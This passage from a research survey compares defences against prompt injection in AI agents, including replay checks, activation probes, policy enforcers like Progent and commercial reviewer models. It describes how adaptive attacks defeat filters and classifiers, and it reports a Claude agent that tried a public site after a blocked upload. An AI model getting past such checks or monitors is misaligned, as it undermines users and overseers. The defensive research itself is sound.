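| Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry | 0% | 82.49% | 4.12% |

No attack succeeded with a third model, GPT-3.5-turbo, either. Without an attack, AgentSentry lowered utility by two percentage points with GPT-4o and five with Qwen3-Max.

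The figures for the two rival systems are much worse than their own teams reported. MELON's team reported false alarms in 9.28% of tasks with GPT-4o, and AttriGuard's team reported no successful attacks. He et al., in turn, measured an average attack success rate of 10.46% for MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 1.27% in MELON's own paper. The benchmark versions and attack texts differed, and AttriGuard's team left out the delegated tasks, but the gaps are still large enough that one team's table is not a sound basis for ranking these systems.

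Most of AgentSentry's advantage in utility comes from letting the agent continue after an alarm. On the office tasks with Qwen3-Max, utility under attack was 92.32% for the full system and 55.36% for a version that stopped the agent at an alarm. Attack success was zero in both cases. The extra replays roughly doubled the time and model calls in that test, from 26 to 50 seconds and from 4.5 to 9.6 calls. On tasks without an attack, the average time rose from 17 to 38 seconds.

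AgentSentry was less effective on longer tasks. Of 96 attacks in which planted text took effect later, passed through the agent's memory or came in pieces from several sources, 11 succeeded. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 matching tasks without an attack.

The designers then built 36 attacks aimed at particular parts of the system. Nineteen worked on the undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. The two that got through supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact. They contained no instruction for the probe to find, so the cleaned result was identical to the original and both scores were zero.

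### When a task really depends on outside content

MELON's nine false alarms with GPT-4o all came from tasks in which the user told the agent to follow instructions found elsewhere. One such AgentDojo task is to pay a bill stored in a file. In the masked run, the agent reads the same bill and proposes the same transfer. The calls match because the bill determines the payment, as the user intended.

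Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms expose real risks, since the agent is following unverified instructions. Their argument is reasonable, because an agent can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. But MELON can't distinguish them either, so its alarm on such a task doesn't indicate whether an attack has occurred.

AttriGuard tends to make the opposite mistake on these tasks. Its second run still contains the user's request to pay the bill, so the payment will probably appear in that run too, whether the bill is honest or forged. He et al. accept this and exclude tasks in which the user lets outside content fully decide an action or a critical argument that the attacker wants to control. They keep tasks with partial delegation, such as emailing Alice if a page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page may determine which of the two gets the email, but an email to Carol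 would require further influence from the text, which the rewriting should weaken.

AttriGuard can also raise false alarms when a legitimate action depends on the exact content of a tool result. Rewriting the result may change that action, so the agent's original call does not recur in the replay. The AgentSentry paper suggests this as a reason for the high false-alarm rates it reports for AttriGuard. AgentSentry has a milder version of the problem, since its cleaning can remove instructions that a task needs. It intervened in 6 of 36 harmless tasks built to resemble the targeted attacks, a much higher rate than on AgentDojo.

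### Reading the model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(hijacked) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers find w and b by training the probe on runs they have labelled as hijacked or normal. This training doesn't change the language model. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system can stop the agent.

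Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), a different team from MELON's, tested such probes in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* on nine open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used AgentDojo's banking environment with four styles of attack, for 576 cases in total. Attackers hijacked the undefended agents in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Six defences that work on the text, such as warnings in the prompt, hardly helped, and all six slightly raised the hijack rate for Qwen3-14B.

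Hijacked agents usually obeyed the injected instructions at the next step, but their word choices were less certain than those of agents in normal runs. This led the researchers to use probes to look for a signal inside the model. They trained each probe on 80% of the runs, tested it on the rest and chose the most informative layer for each model.

They also compared two moments at which to take the reading. One is when the model reads the tool's output, and the other is when it writes its next tool call. The table gives the share of hijacked runs that the probe detected when the threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of normal runs:

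| Model | Writing the call | Reading the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.00% | 97.12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.96% | 98.68% |

For all nine models, the probes detected between 85.71% and 100% of hijacked runs while the model read the tool's output. A simpler method, which measures how far a hidden state points in the typical "hijacked" direction, was much less consistent. With Llama 3 8B, this method worked better while the model wrote the tool call than while it read the output, so the finding about timing may not hold for every method.

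### What the probe may be detecting

Reading the activations early means the system can stop the agent before it generates a harmful tool call. But the agent hasn't acted on the injected text yet, so the probe may be detecting the planted instructions rather than the agent's decision to obey them.

The published results can't distinguish between these possibilities. Every attack succeeded against three of the nine models, so the normal examples for those models presumably came from runs without an attack. A probe could score perfectly on them just by detecting planted text. A better test would include many runs in which the agent reads planted text and ignores it.

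The probes were also trained and tested on the same banking tasks and styles of attack, which makes high scores easier to reach than on unfamiliar attacks. Zhu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tries to hide from the probe. The 5% false-alarm rate could be a serious problem in longer tasks. If it applied separately to each tool result, an agent that read seven results would set off at least one false alarm in about 30% of harmless tasks.

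A developer who uses a commercial model through its provider's interface normally can't see the model's hidden states, so only the provider could run a probe. Replays don't require this access. Wang and colleagues write that existing detectors that read hidden states mostly reject a request when they find something unusual, although the same signals could help show which part of the text caused the problem.

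### Compared with checks on the path

With replays and probes, developers don't have to work out in advance which calls a task needs or which sources may supply each argument. These methods can also catch an attack that stays within the permitted calls. In half of AgentSentry's tests on longer tasks, the agent sent an authorised email to the right person, but planted text had made it collect extra material for the message. With the trend rule on, 7 of these 48 attacks succeeded, compared with 43 without it. IPIGuard's graph would allow the extra reading, because it lets the agent add calls that only retrieve information.

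If the user instead asks the agent to email the contact person listed on a web page, PACT blocks the email by default, whether or not an attacker has replaced the address. AttriGuard would probably allow the email in both cases, since its rewriting keeps facts such as addresses. Replaying the agent can show that a call depends on an instruction, but not whether a fact is true.

A fixed plan can rule out a call altogether, while a replay only samples the model's behaviour. He and colleagues still saw results vary between runs with randomness set as low as possible. No attack succeeded against AgentSentry in 949 cases, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39% at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark, and an attacker who knows the defence has good reason to try a different kind.

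## Do the checks hold against attackers who know them?

Most tests of these defences use attacks that somebody wrote before the defence existed. A team that runs its monitor on AgentDojo finds out how the monitor copes with AgentDojo's planted texts, but a real attacker can write a different text, see whether it works and change it. Let s(x, D) be the share of cases in which planted text x succeeds against defence D. A fixed benchmark measures

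s(x₀, D)

for a text x₀ chosen in advance. An attacker who adapts is looking for

max s(x, D)

over all the texts x that the attacker could plant. An adaptive test searches for this maximum. No search can cover every text, so the highest rate it finds is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on prompt injection attacks published up to October 2025 used automated optimisation to produce the injected text, but that researchers still tested defences mainly against handwritten templates.

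A well-known attack template also loses its value as a test. Li and colleagues, who built AgentDyn, suspect that developers have trained newer models on the template that AgentDojo made standard. In the tests for *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence, that template succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in about one of 389 cases, so almost any defence tested with it on that model would look near-perfect.

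### Repeated attempts

Benchmarks usually count one attempt per case, but an attacker can try many times, for example by posting a hundred web pages. For some models, the system cards Anthropic publishes at release report results for repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

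If attempts were independent and each had probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after 20 attempts. The measured rate was much lower even after 200, so attacks presumably failed every time in some of the test situations and succeeded quickly in others. The risk to a deployed agent therefore depends heavily on which kind of situation it is in.

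Coding results had been much worse a few months earlier, when 63.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded within a hundred attempts. Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario. These single rates don't show how success grows with repeated attempts. Opus 4.8 also did worse here than the older Opus 4.6 did in its coding test, which suggests that the tests differ.

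Anthropic's later summaries describe further progress without giving rates. The company reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, and then called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some kinds of malicious instructions. None of the rates above describes Anthropic's newest model; that model's November card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on prompt injection.

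### Filters under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had been reported as near-perfect, but the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. *AutoDojo* points out that all twelve relied on prompting, training or filtering, and that none restricted the agent's actions from outside the model.

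AutoDojo covers both kinds. Its attacker gets six rounds to improve each attack and learns only how often each version succeeded. It doesn't know which defence the agent has, if any. The main tests use AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments, which together have 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | What it examines | Utility without attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
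|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Incoming text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Incoming text | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Incoming text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Tool calls | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Tool calls and incoming text | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Origin of arguments | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Plan and origin of arguments | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

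PIGuard, a classifier built to recognise injections, stopped every fixed attack but missed more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. Giving the attacker twelve rounds instead of six raised that share only slightly, to 30.8%. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model, attack success against PIGuard rose from zero with the fixed attack to 8.2% with the adaptive one. That is higher than the fixed attack's success rate on the same model with no defence. PIGuard also lowered utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

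In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. AutoDojo has to return a newly written text, even when one of the attacks it started from worked better. A real attacker could use whichever attack succeeds more often, so the higher of the two figures is the safer estimate.

### An independent test of Progent

Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. Its developers attacked the model that makes the updates and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% with GPT-4o. But developers may not be the best people to break their own system. *AutoDojo* cites an image-recognition study in which researchers broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

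In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and paired each task with every injection task in the same environment. By AgentDojo's task counts, that makes 160 attack cases. They ran each condition three times on this fixed subsample. Their adaptive attack was a single handmade template aimed at Progent's policy updates.

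| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut average attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. With Progent in place, the standard attack succeeded about six times per run and the adaptive attack about four times, a difference too small to mean much.

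The results hardly varied between the three runs, but all three used the same tasks and the model's lowest randomness setting, so the agreement doesn't show what would happen on other tasks. The workspace environment adds nothing to the comparison because its attack success rate was zero. Narisetty and colleagues found that the agent there had read the planted text and carried on answering the user's question. Without that environment, Progent reduces the attack success rate from about 39% to about 6%.

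A more serious gap is that the researchers never ran the adaptive attack on the agent without Progent, which would have helped show how much of the defence's 2.6% result was due to Progent. They suspect that the wording aimed at the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey, and they concede that the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. AutoDojo did include this comparison. Its attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases against undefended GPT-4o-mini, so Progent's 7.7% in that test is better evidence that the defence works.

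With this protection, average utility under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. All of the loss came from Slack and workspace tasks, where the agent completed about half as many as before. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one defence, one weak model and one handmade attack. They also left out the travel tasks, on which the small model got stuck in very long loops. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle as Progent and stands to gain if checks outside the model look strong. That is a reason for caution, but they published the drawbacks along with the result and describe it as consistent with their view, not as proof of it. AutoDojo's team, which has no evident stake in Progent, got broadly similar results, with adaptive attack success between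 0.5% and 7.7% across five models.

### A rule compared with a classifier

There is good reason to expect this difference between Progent and the filters. A classifier checks text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can keep rewording it until a version both passes the classifier and steers the agent. A rule about tool calls applies to the call itself, so if the policy allows email only to the boss, no rewording of the web page will get an email to a stranger past it. Narisetty and colleagues argue that the attacker must either reach the goal through actions that the policy already allows or subvert a check that isn't a model. Both look harder than fooling a classifier.

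AutoDojo's results mostly fit this pattern. CaMeL and ROPE both restrict where an argument may come from, and adaptive attacks barely changed the attack success rates against them. The highest rate against CaMeL on any of the five models was 1.8%, the same as under the fixed attack, and all the successful attacks were in the travel environment. DRIFT fixes a plan first but also has a model judge whether instructions in outside text conflict with the user's task. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the success rate against it on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 3.9% to 9.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 0.3% to 1.5%).

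But an attacker may not need a forbidden action, since a false account number can redirect a payment that the policy allows. How much room this leaves depends on how much the user's request leaves open. *AutoDojo* sorts AgentDojo's tasks on this basis, as it does AgentDyn's. These are the adaptive attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini:

| What the user left open | Attack cases | PIGuard | Progent |
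|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 17.3% | 3.1% |
| An argument | 238 | 31.1% | 10.1% |
| The action | 24 | 54.2% | 8.3% |

Progent is safer than PIGuard in every row, but about three times as many attacks got through when the user left out an argument as when the request was complete. Its figure in the last row is low because, when a request doesn't name an action, Progent's policy often permits just read-only tools, which stops the attack but may well stop the task too. Still, with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5 of the 24 adaptive attacks in that group succeeded against Progent, compared with one of the fixed attacks. These numbers are small, but they come from the kind of request that a fixed rule handles worst.

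The other objection is that many of these checks rely partly on a model's judgement, so an attacker who can mislead the model doesn't have to break a rule. Progent's software applies its policy exactly, but a model writes and updates that policy. Narisetty and colleagues left Progent on its default setting, which lets updates add permissions as well as remove them, so in their test Progent enforced whatever a seven-billion-parameter model had decided. AgentArmor also relies on a model's judgement, as does PACT in doubtful cases.

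Neither adaptive test used the strongest possible attacker. AutoDojo's attacker didn't know which defence it faced, and the attacker in Narisetty and colleagues' test knew the defence but had only one template. Neither study optimised an attack using the model's internal weights. Narisetty and colleagues also didn't test an attack that uses only actions the policy allows, but they name this as their next study.

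A published protocol for a fuller test gives the attacker the policy and several ways to attack it, including false signals about where data came from, attempts to win the user's approval, and leaks through side channels. Besides attack success and utility, testers would record how often the monitor prompts the user for approval. That measure seems important, because users who are prompted constantly will learn to say yes.

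### Tasks that change along the way

A check can also withstand attacks by preventing nearly everything. AgentDyn's changing tasks can expose this. These are Li and colleagues' results with GPT-4o, using AgentDojo's standard attack template:

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
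| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The tool filter picks the permitted tools at the start, so it removes some that turn out to be necessary later. Progent makes mistakes when writing rules for so many tools, and these build up over a long task until it blocks almost every useful tool. It did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended agent (25.0% compared with 51.7%).

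CaMeL's attack success rate of zero is not evidence that it resists attacks, because it also scored zero on utility, and an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker very little to hijack. The utility score is itself in doubt, since SARA's developers measured a higher one on their version of the benchmark. Either utility figure is a large drop from CaMeL's scores on AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues also tested Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injections. It kept 55.0% utility without an attack and 53.4% under attack, far more than any of the external checks. However, attacks succeeded in 9.0% of cases, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. Adaptive attacks have broken this type of defence before, and the attacks in AgentDyn are fixed rather than adaptive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are weak against the latest models and say they were mainly measuring utility.

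AgentDyn is stricter on the attacker than AgentDojo because it places planted text only where an outsider could realistically put it, such as an advertising banner on a web page. But Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish its task without asking the user to confirm anything, because agents kept stopping to ask. Some of those questions may have been sensible, and agents get no credit for them in the benchmark.

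*AutoDojo* also ran adaptive attacks on AgentDyn's tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent completed only 6.7% of tasks and still let through 15.2% of fixed attacks and 12.7% of adaptive ones, so its low utility did not come with good security. Attack success against DRIFT roughly doubled, from 3.6% with fixed attacks to 7.7% with adaptive ones.

ROPE performed best. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time against it, and utility was 43.3%, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time, but utility fell from 36.7% to 25.0%. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so this result needs independent testing.

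## What do the checks cost, and where are they in use?

Of the designs described so far, FIDES is the closest to being a product. In May 2026, Microsoft added it to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also check what their agents do, but they rely more on the judgement of a second model and of the user.

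### FIDES in Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces the feature with an agent that sorts bug reports. The agent can read reports that anyone may have posted, read and write the project's files, and post public comments. Its developer has to annotate two things:

- *Each source of data* gets an integrity label and a confidentiality label. A bug report is untrusted, and it is public or private depending on the project.
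- *Each tool that changes or sends something* gets a limit on what the agent may have read beforehand. FIDES blocks the file-writing tool once the agent has read anything untrusted, and the comment tool once it has read anything private.

Both limits apply to a whole call, so they can't express a rule such as "the recipient must be trusted, but the body need not be", the distinction PACT makes. They can also hinder long tasks, since one untrusted item restricts the rest of the run unless the developer removes that item or keeps the default setting, which hides such items from the planning model.

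Microsoft has given two accounts of what happens when a developer forgets a label. In its May announcement, Microsoft warns that FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted and public, a weakness that Narisetty and colleagues also noticed. Its undated documentation lists the default for a tool's output as untrusted and public. The second default is much safer against takeover, since a forgotten label leads to a blocked action instead of an unnoticed attack. But a private file without a label still counts as public, so the limit on the comment tool wouldn't stop the agent from posting its contents.

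When a call breaks a rule, FIDES normally stops it before it runs and returns an error. Developers can instead have FIDES ask the user, who sees the tool's name and the label that caused the block and can override it. A trial setting tracks labels without blocking anything, so developers can first try their rules on an existing agent. So far the feature works only in Python, and the announcement contains no test results.

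### Reviewer models in coding agents

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write and run programs on a user's computer. Both used to ask the user for approval before many actions, and both can now send most of those approval requests to a model instead.

Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it may edit project files and run local commands. Ordinary software enforces the boundary. If Codex needs to cross it, for example to use the network, a feature called Auto-review passes the request to a separate agent for review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in three, compared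 with the 720 interruptions that manual approval would have required.

Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, the company said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit the current project without review. A classifier judges most other actions. It first gives a quick yes or no, and if the answer is to block, it judges the action again with written reasoning.

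The two reviewers receive different inputs. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists relevant tool outputs among the reviewer's inputs, so planted text can reach it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Text on a hostile web page can't reach this classifier directly, but the classifier also has no record of where a tool call's arguments came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the number might come from a lookup or the agent might have made it up. Anthropic accepts this lack of provenance information, which PACT and CXI are designed to provide.

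In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. OpenAI's reviewer rejected 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, and 90.2% when the test also covered deletions and altered data. Trębacz and colleagues argue that many of the extra misses in the broader test weren't serious.

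Outside testers reported worse figures for both. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks meant to expose the Claude Code classifier's failures, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the result is evidence about the models more than about the check. The results for Codex are more informative, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic, which paid for that test, competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

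OpenAI's red team also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer deterministic guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Checks in browsers

Google's Chrome has an agent that can click and type on websites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each action the agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. Parker names CaMeL as a partial inspiration, although Chrome's planning model reads web pages and CaMeL's never does.

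Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type, so a hijacked agent could pass data only to the second group. The first version had only the second list. Chrome's other checks include fixed rules that restrict web addresses written by the model to known public ones and require the user's confirmation before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites.

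OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a narrower check called Safe Url, which covers ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the Deep Research tool. It checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, OpenAI either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has the agent try another way. Dongol's example, where an agent puts an account number into a web address, is this kind of leak. OpenAI's guarantee covers only leaks through the address itself, not whether the page is trustworthy.

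| Product | What checks an action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework | Labels and fixed rules | Experimental and optional |
| Codex | A sandbox, then a reviewer model | Released as an optional mode |
| Claude Code | Fixed rules, then a classifier | Default on individual and team plans |
| Chrome | Site limits, fixed rules and a critic model | First version described in December 2025 |
| ChatGPT and Atlas | Safe Url and user confirmations | In use |

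In these accounts, no company describes holding an agent to a complete plan made in advance, setting a separate trust level for each argument, or giving outsiders a signed trace, and all three remain research designs.

### Approval by habit

Checks that can't settle a case often pass it to the user, who usually approves it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they do read some requests.

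Anthropic tested their attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and 110 got past both the tester and the classifier. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is still very large.

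Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the check off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts disabled, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands skip the prompt. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", an approval that covers almost anything a program can do.

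Narisetty and colleagues object that when a system asks the user to endorse an action based on untrusted content, an attacker can also target the user. If fixed rules decide when to ask, planted text can't suppress the question, but it may still influence what the user sees. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* suggests that prompts should display the data's origin and trust labels, which the attacker can't change, but it leaves the design of such prompts to future work.

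### Measuring autonomy

The same paper argues that researchers have overlooked a benefit of fixed rules, which is that they reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. It defines autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without approval while remaining secure. In the experiments, the team measured this in two ways. One is the total number of approvals needed across all successfully completed tasks. The other is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each:

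TCR@k = (tasks completed with no more than k approvals) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 therefore counts only tasks that the agent finished on its own. Earlier papers compared a defended agent's TCR@0 with the completion rate of an undefended agent that could act freely. The team considers this unfair, because a real undefended agent would have to stop for approval before every consequential action.

Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. Unlike the original, it has access to the rules and the current labels, so it can look for a plan that follows the rules. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten things to do, the user answers one question instead of ten. That saves effort but makes that one answer much more important, because an endorsed email counts as trusted even if the user missed something in it.

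The team ran four agents on AgentDojo five times each, without attacks, and assumed that a person would approve every blocked step in a successful run. These are the results with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model:

| Agent | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
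| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks overall (75.7% compared with 73.2%).

The second benchmark, WASP, has 84 cases in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit containing planted text meant to divert it. Across four models, the ordinary agent was diverted in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases and averaged between one and about four approvals per task. Prudentia was never diverted and needed no approvals. With every model, it also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because the planted text no longer disrupted its work. But these tasks are the easiest for this kind of defence, because the user only ever asks for a comment or an upvote and the agent never has to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

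The Prudentia study had no human participants, and its security claim assumes that a person would stop every harmful action they were asked to approve. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking for approval less often won't be enough by itself to make people catch them. The study's baseline has also become less typical, since agents with a reviewer model also rarely stop for approval, and the study doesn't compare Prudentia with one.

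### Labels, contracts and gaps in coverage

With fixed rules, users make fewer decisions because developers make more of them beforehand. Microsoft leaves developers responsible for validating inputs, securing data flows and configuring tools.

Someone has to assign the first trust label wherever data enters the system. Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail at this step, over questions such as which header, stretch of text or upstream agent to trust. In Microsoft's example, a bug report's title, body and author's name arrive together and get one untrusted label. Separate labels would let the agent use more of the report, but each would be another chance to mislabel data.

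Each tool also needs a contract that states what it may do and with which data. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block, but by default its classifier treats only the current code repository as trusted. An organisation has to list its own domains, storage and internal services, or the classifier may mistake ordinary work for a leak. Even specialists can easily make errors, as the audit of CXI's policies showed.

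The third job is to make sure no action bypasses the check. Claude Code suspends broad user permissions when auto mode starts, because they would let the agent run almost any command without the classifier checking it. Anthropic concedes that its list of such permissions can't be complete. Agents do look for other routes. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. Codex's reviewer never sees actions that stay inside the sandbox, so a sandbox that allows too much also weakens the review.

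Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools without changes to the agent's code, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. Both still need rules that fit the tools, and writing those rules can be harder than installation.

### Overheads and lost tasks

The figures below roughly show each system's overhead on AgentDojo, based on the tests in earlier sections and Narisetty and colleagues' survey. They come from different teams, models and versions of the benchmark, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful.

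| System | Change in user tasks completed, in percentage points | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| IPIGuard | −1 | About twice the tokens |
| CaMeL | −7 to −32 | 2.8 times the input tokens |
| FIDES | −16 to −46, depending on the environment | A second model reads hidden text |
| PACT | −4 to −13 | Model calls in doubtful cases |
| AgentArmor | −1 | A model traces influences before each call |
| Progent | −9, or −18 under attack with a small model | About 15 times the model calls with the small model |
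| MELON | −7 to −12 | About twice the model cost |
| AttriGuard | +10 to −5 | Nearly three times as long |
| AgentSentry | −2 to −5 | About twice as long |

The number of tasks an agent completes with CaMeL varies widely with the setting. Its developers reported that with o3 it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, but other teams measured far larger losses with weaker models. The small losses in the table may be specific to AgentDojo, since IPIGuard's loss was far larger on AgentDyn.

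The 2005 version of control-flow integrity (CFI) slowed ordinary programs by about a fifth, but many of the agent checks at least double some part of the cost because they run a language model again. Commercial reviewers keep costs down by examining few actions or using little computation on each. In OpenAI's illustrative example, the reviewer examined 7.2% of actions. Anthropic's classifier generates one token for most actions it checks, and the company no longer charges individual and team subscribers for the classifier.

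### Advice from national agencies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) favours fixed limits on what an agent can do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, one of its technical directors, recommends deterministic safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and points readers to CaMeL and to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' design patterns. He also endorses the rule of thumb that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to powerful tools.

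He is sceptical of filters that look for known attack phrases, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He advises operators to log tool calls and watch for failed ones, which may reveal an attacker still refining an attack. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

FIDES and the Codex sandbox are closer to the NCSC's recommendations than the reviewer models that now decide most borderline cases. Those models may still be a sensible addition, because people rarely catch a dangerous command.

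In May, the Australian Signals Directorate followed with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with the American agencies CISA and the National Security Agency and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity centres (CISA, 2026). In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and only for low-risk tasks, with strict limits on privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. Approval prompts would be a poor form of oversight if tired users accepted them by reflex. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave examples of oversight that require less from the user at each step, including alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and their outcomes, and a way to halt the agent.
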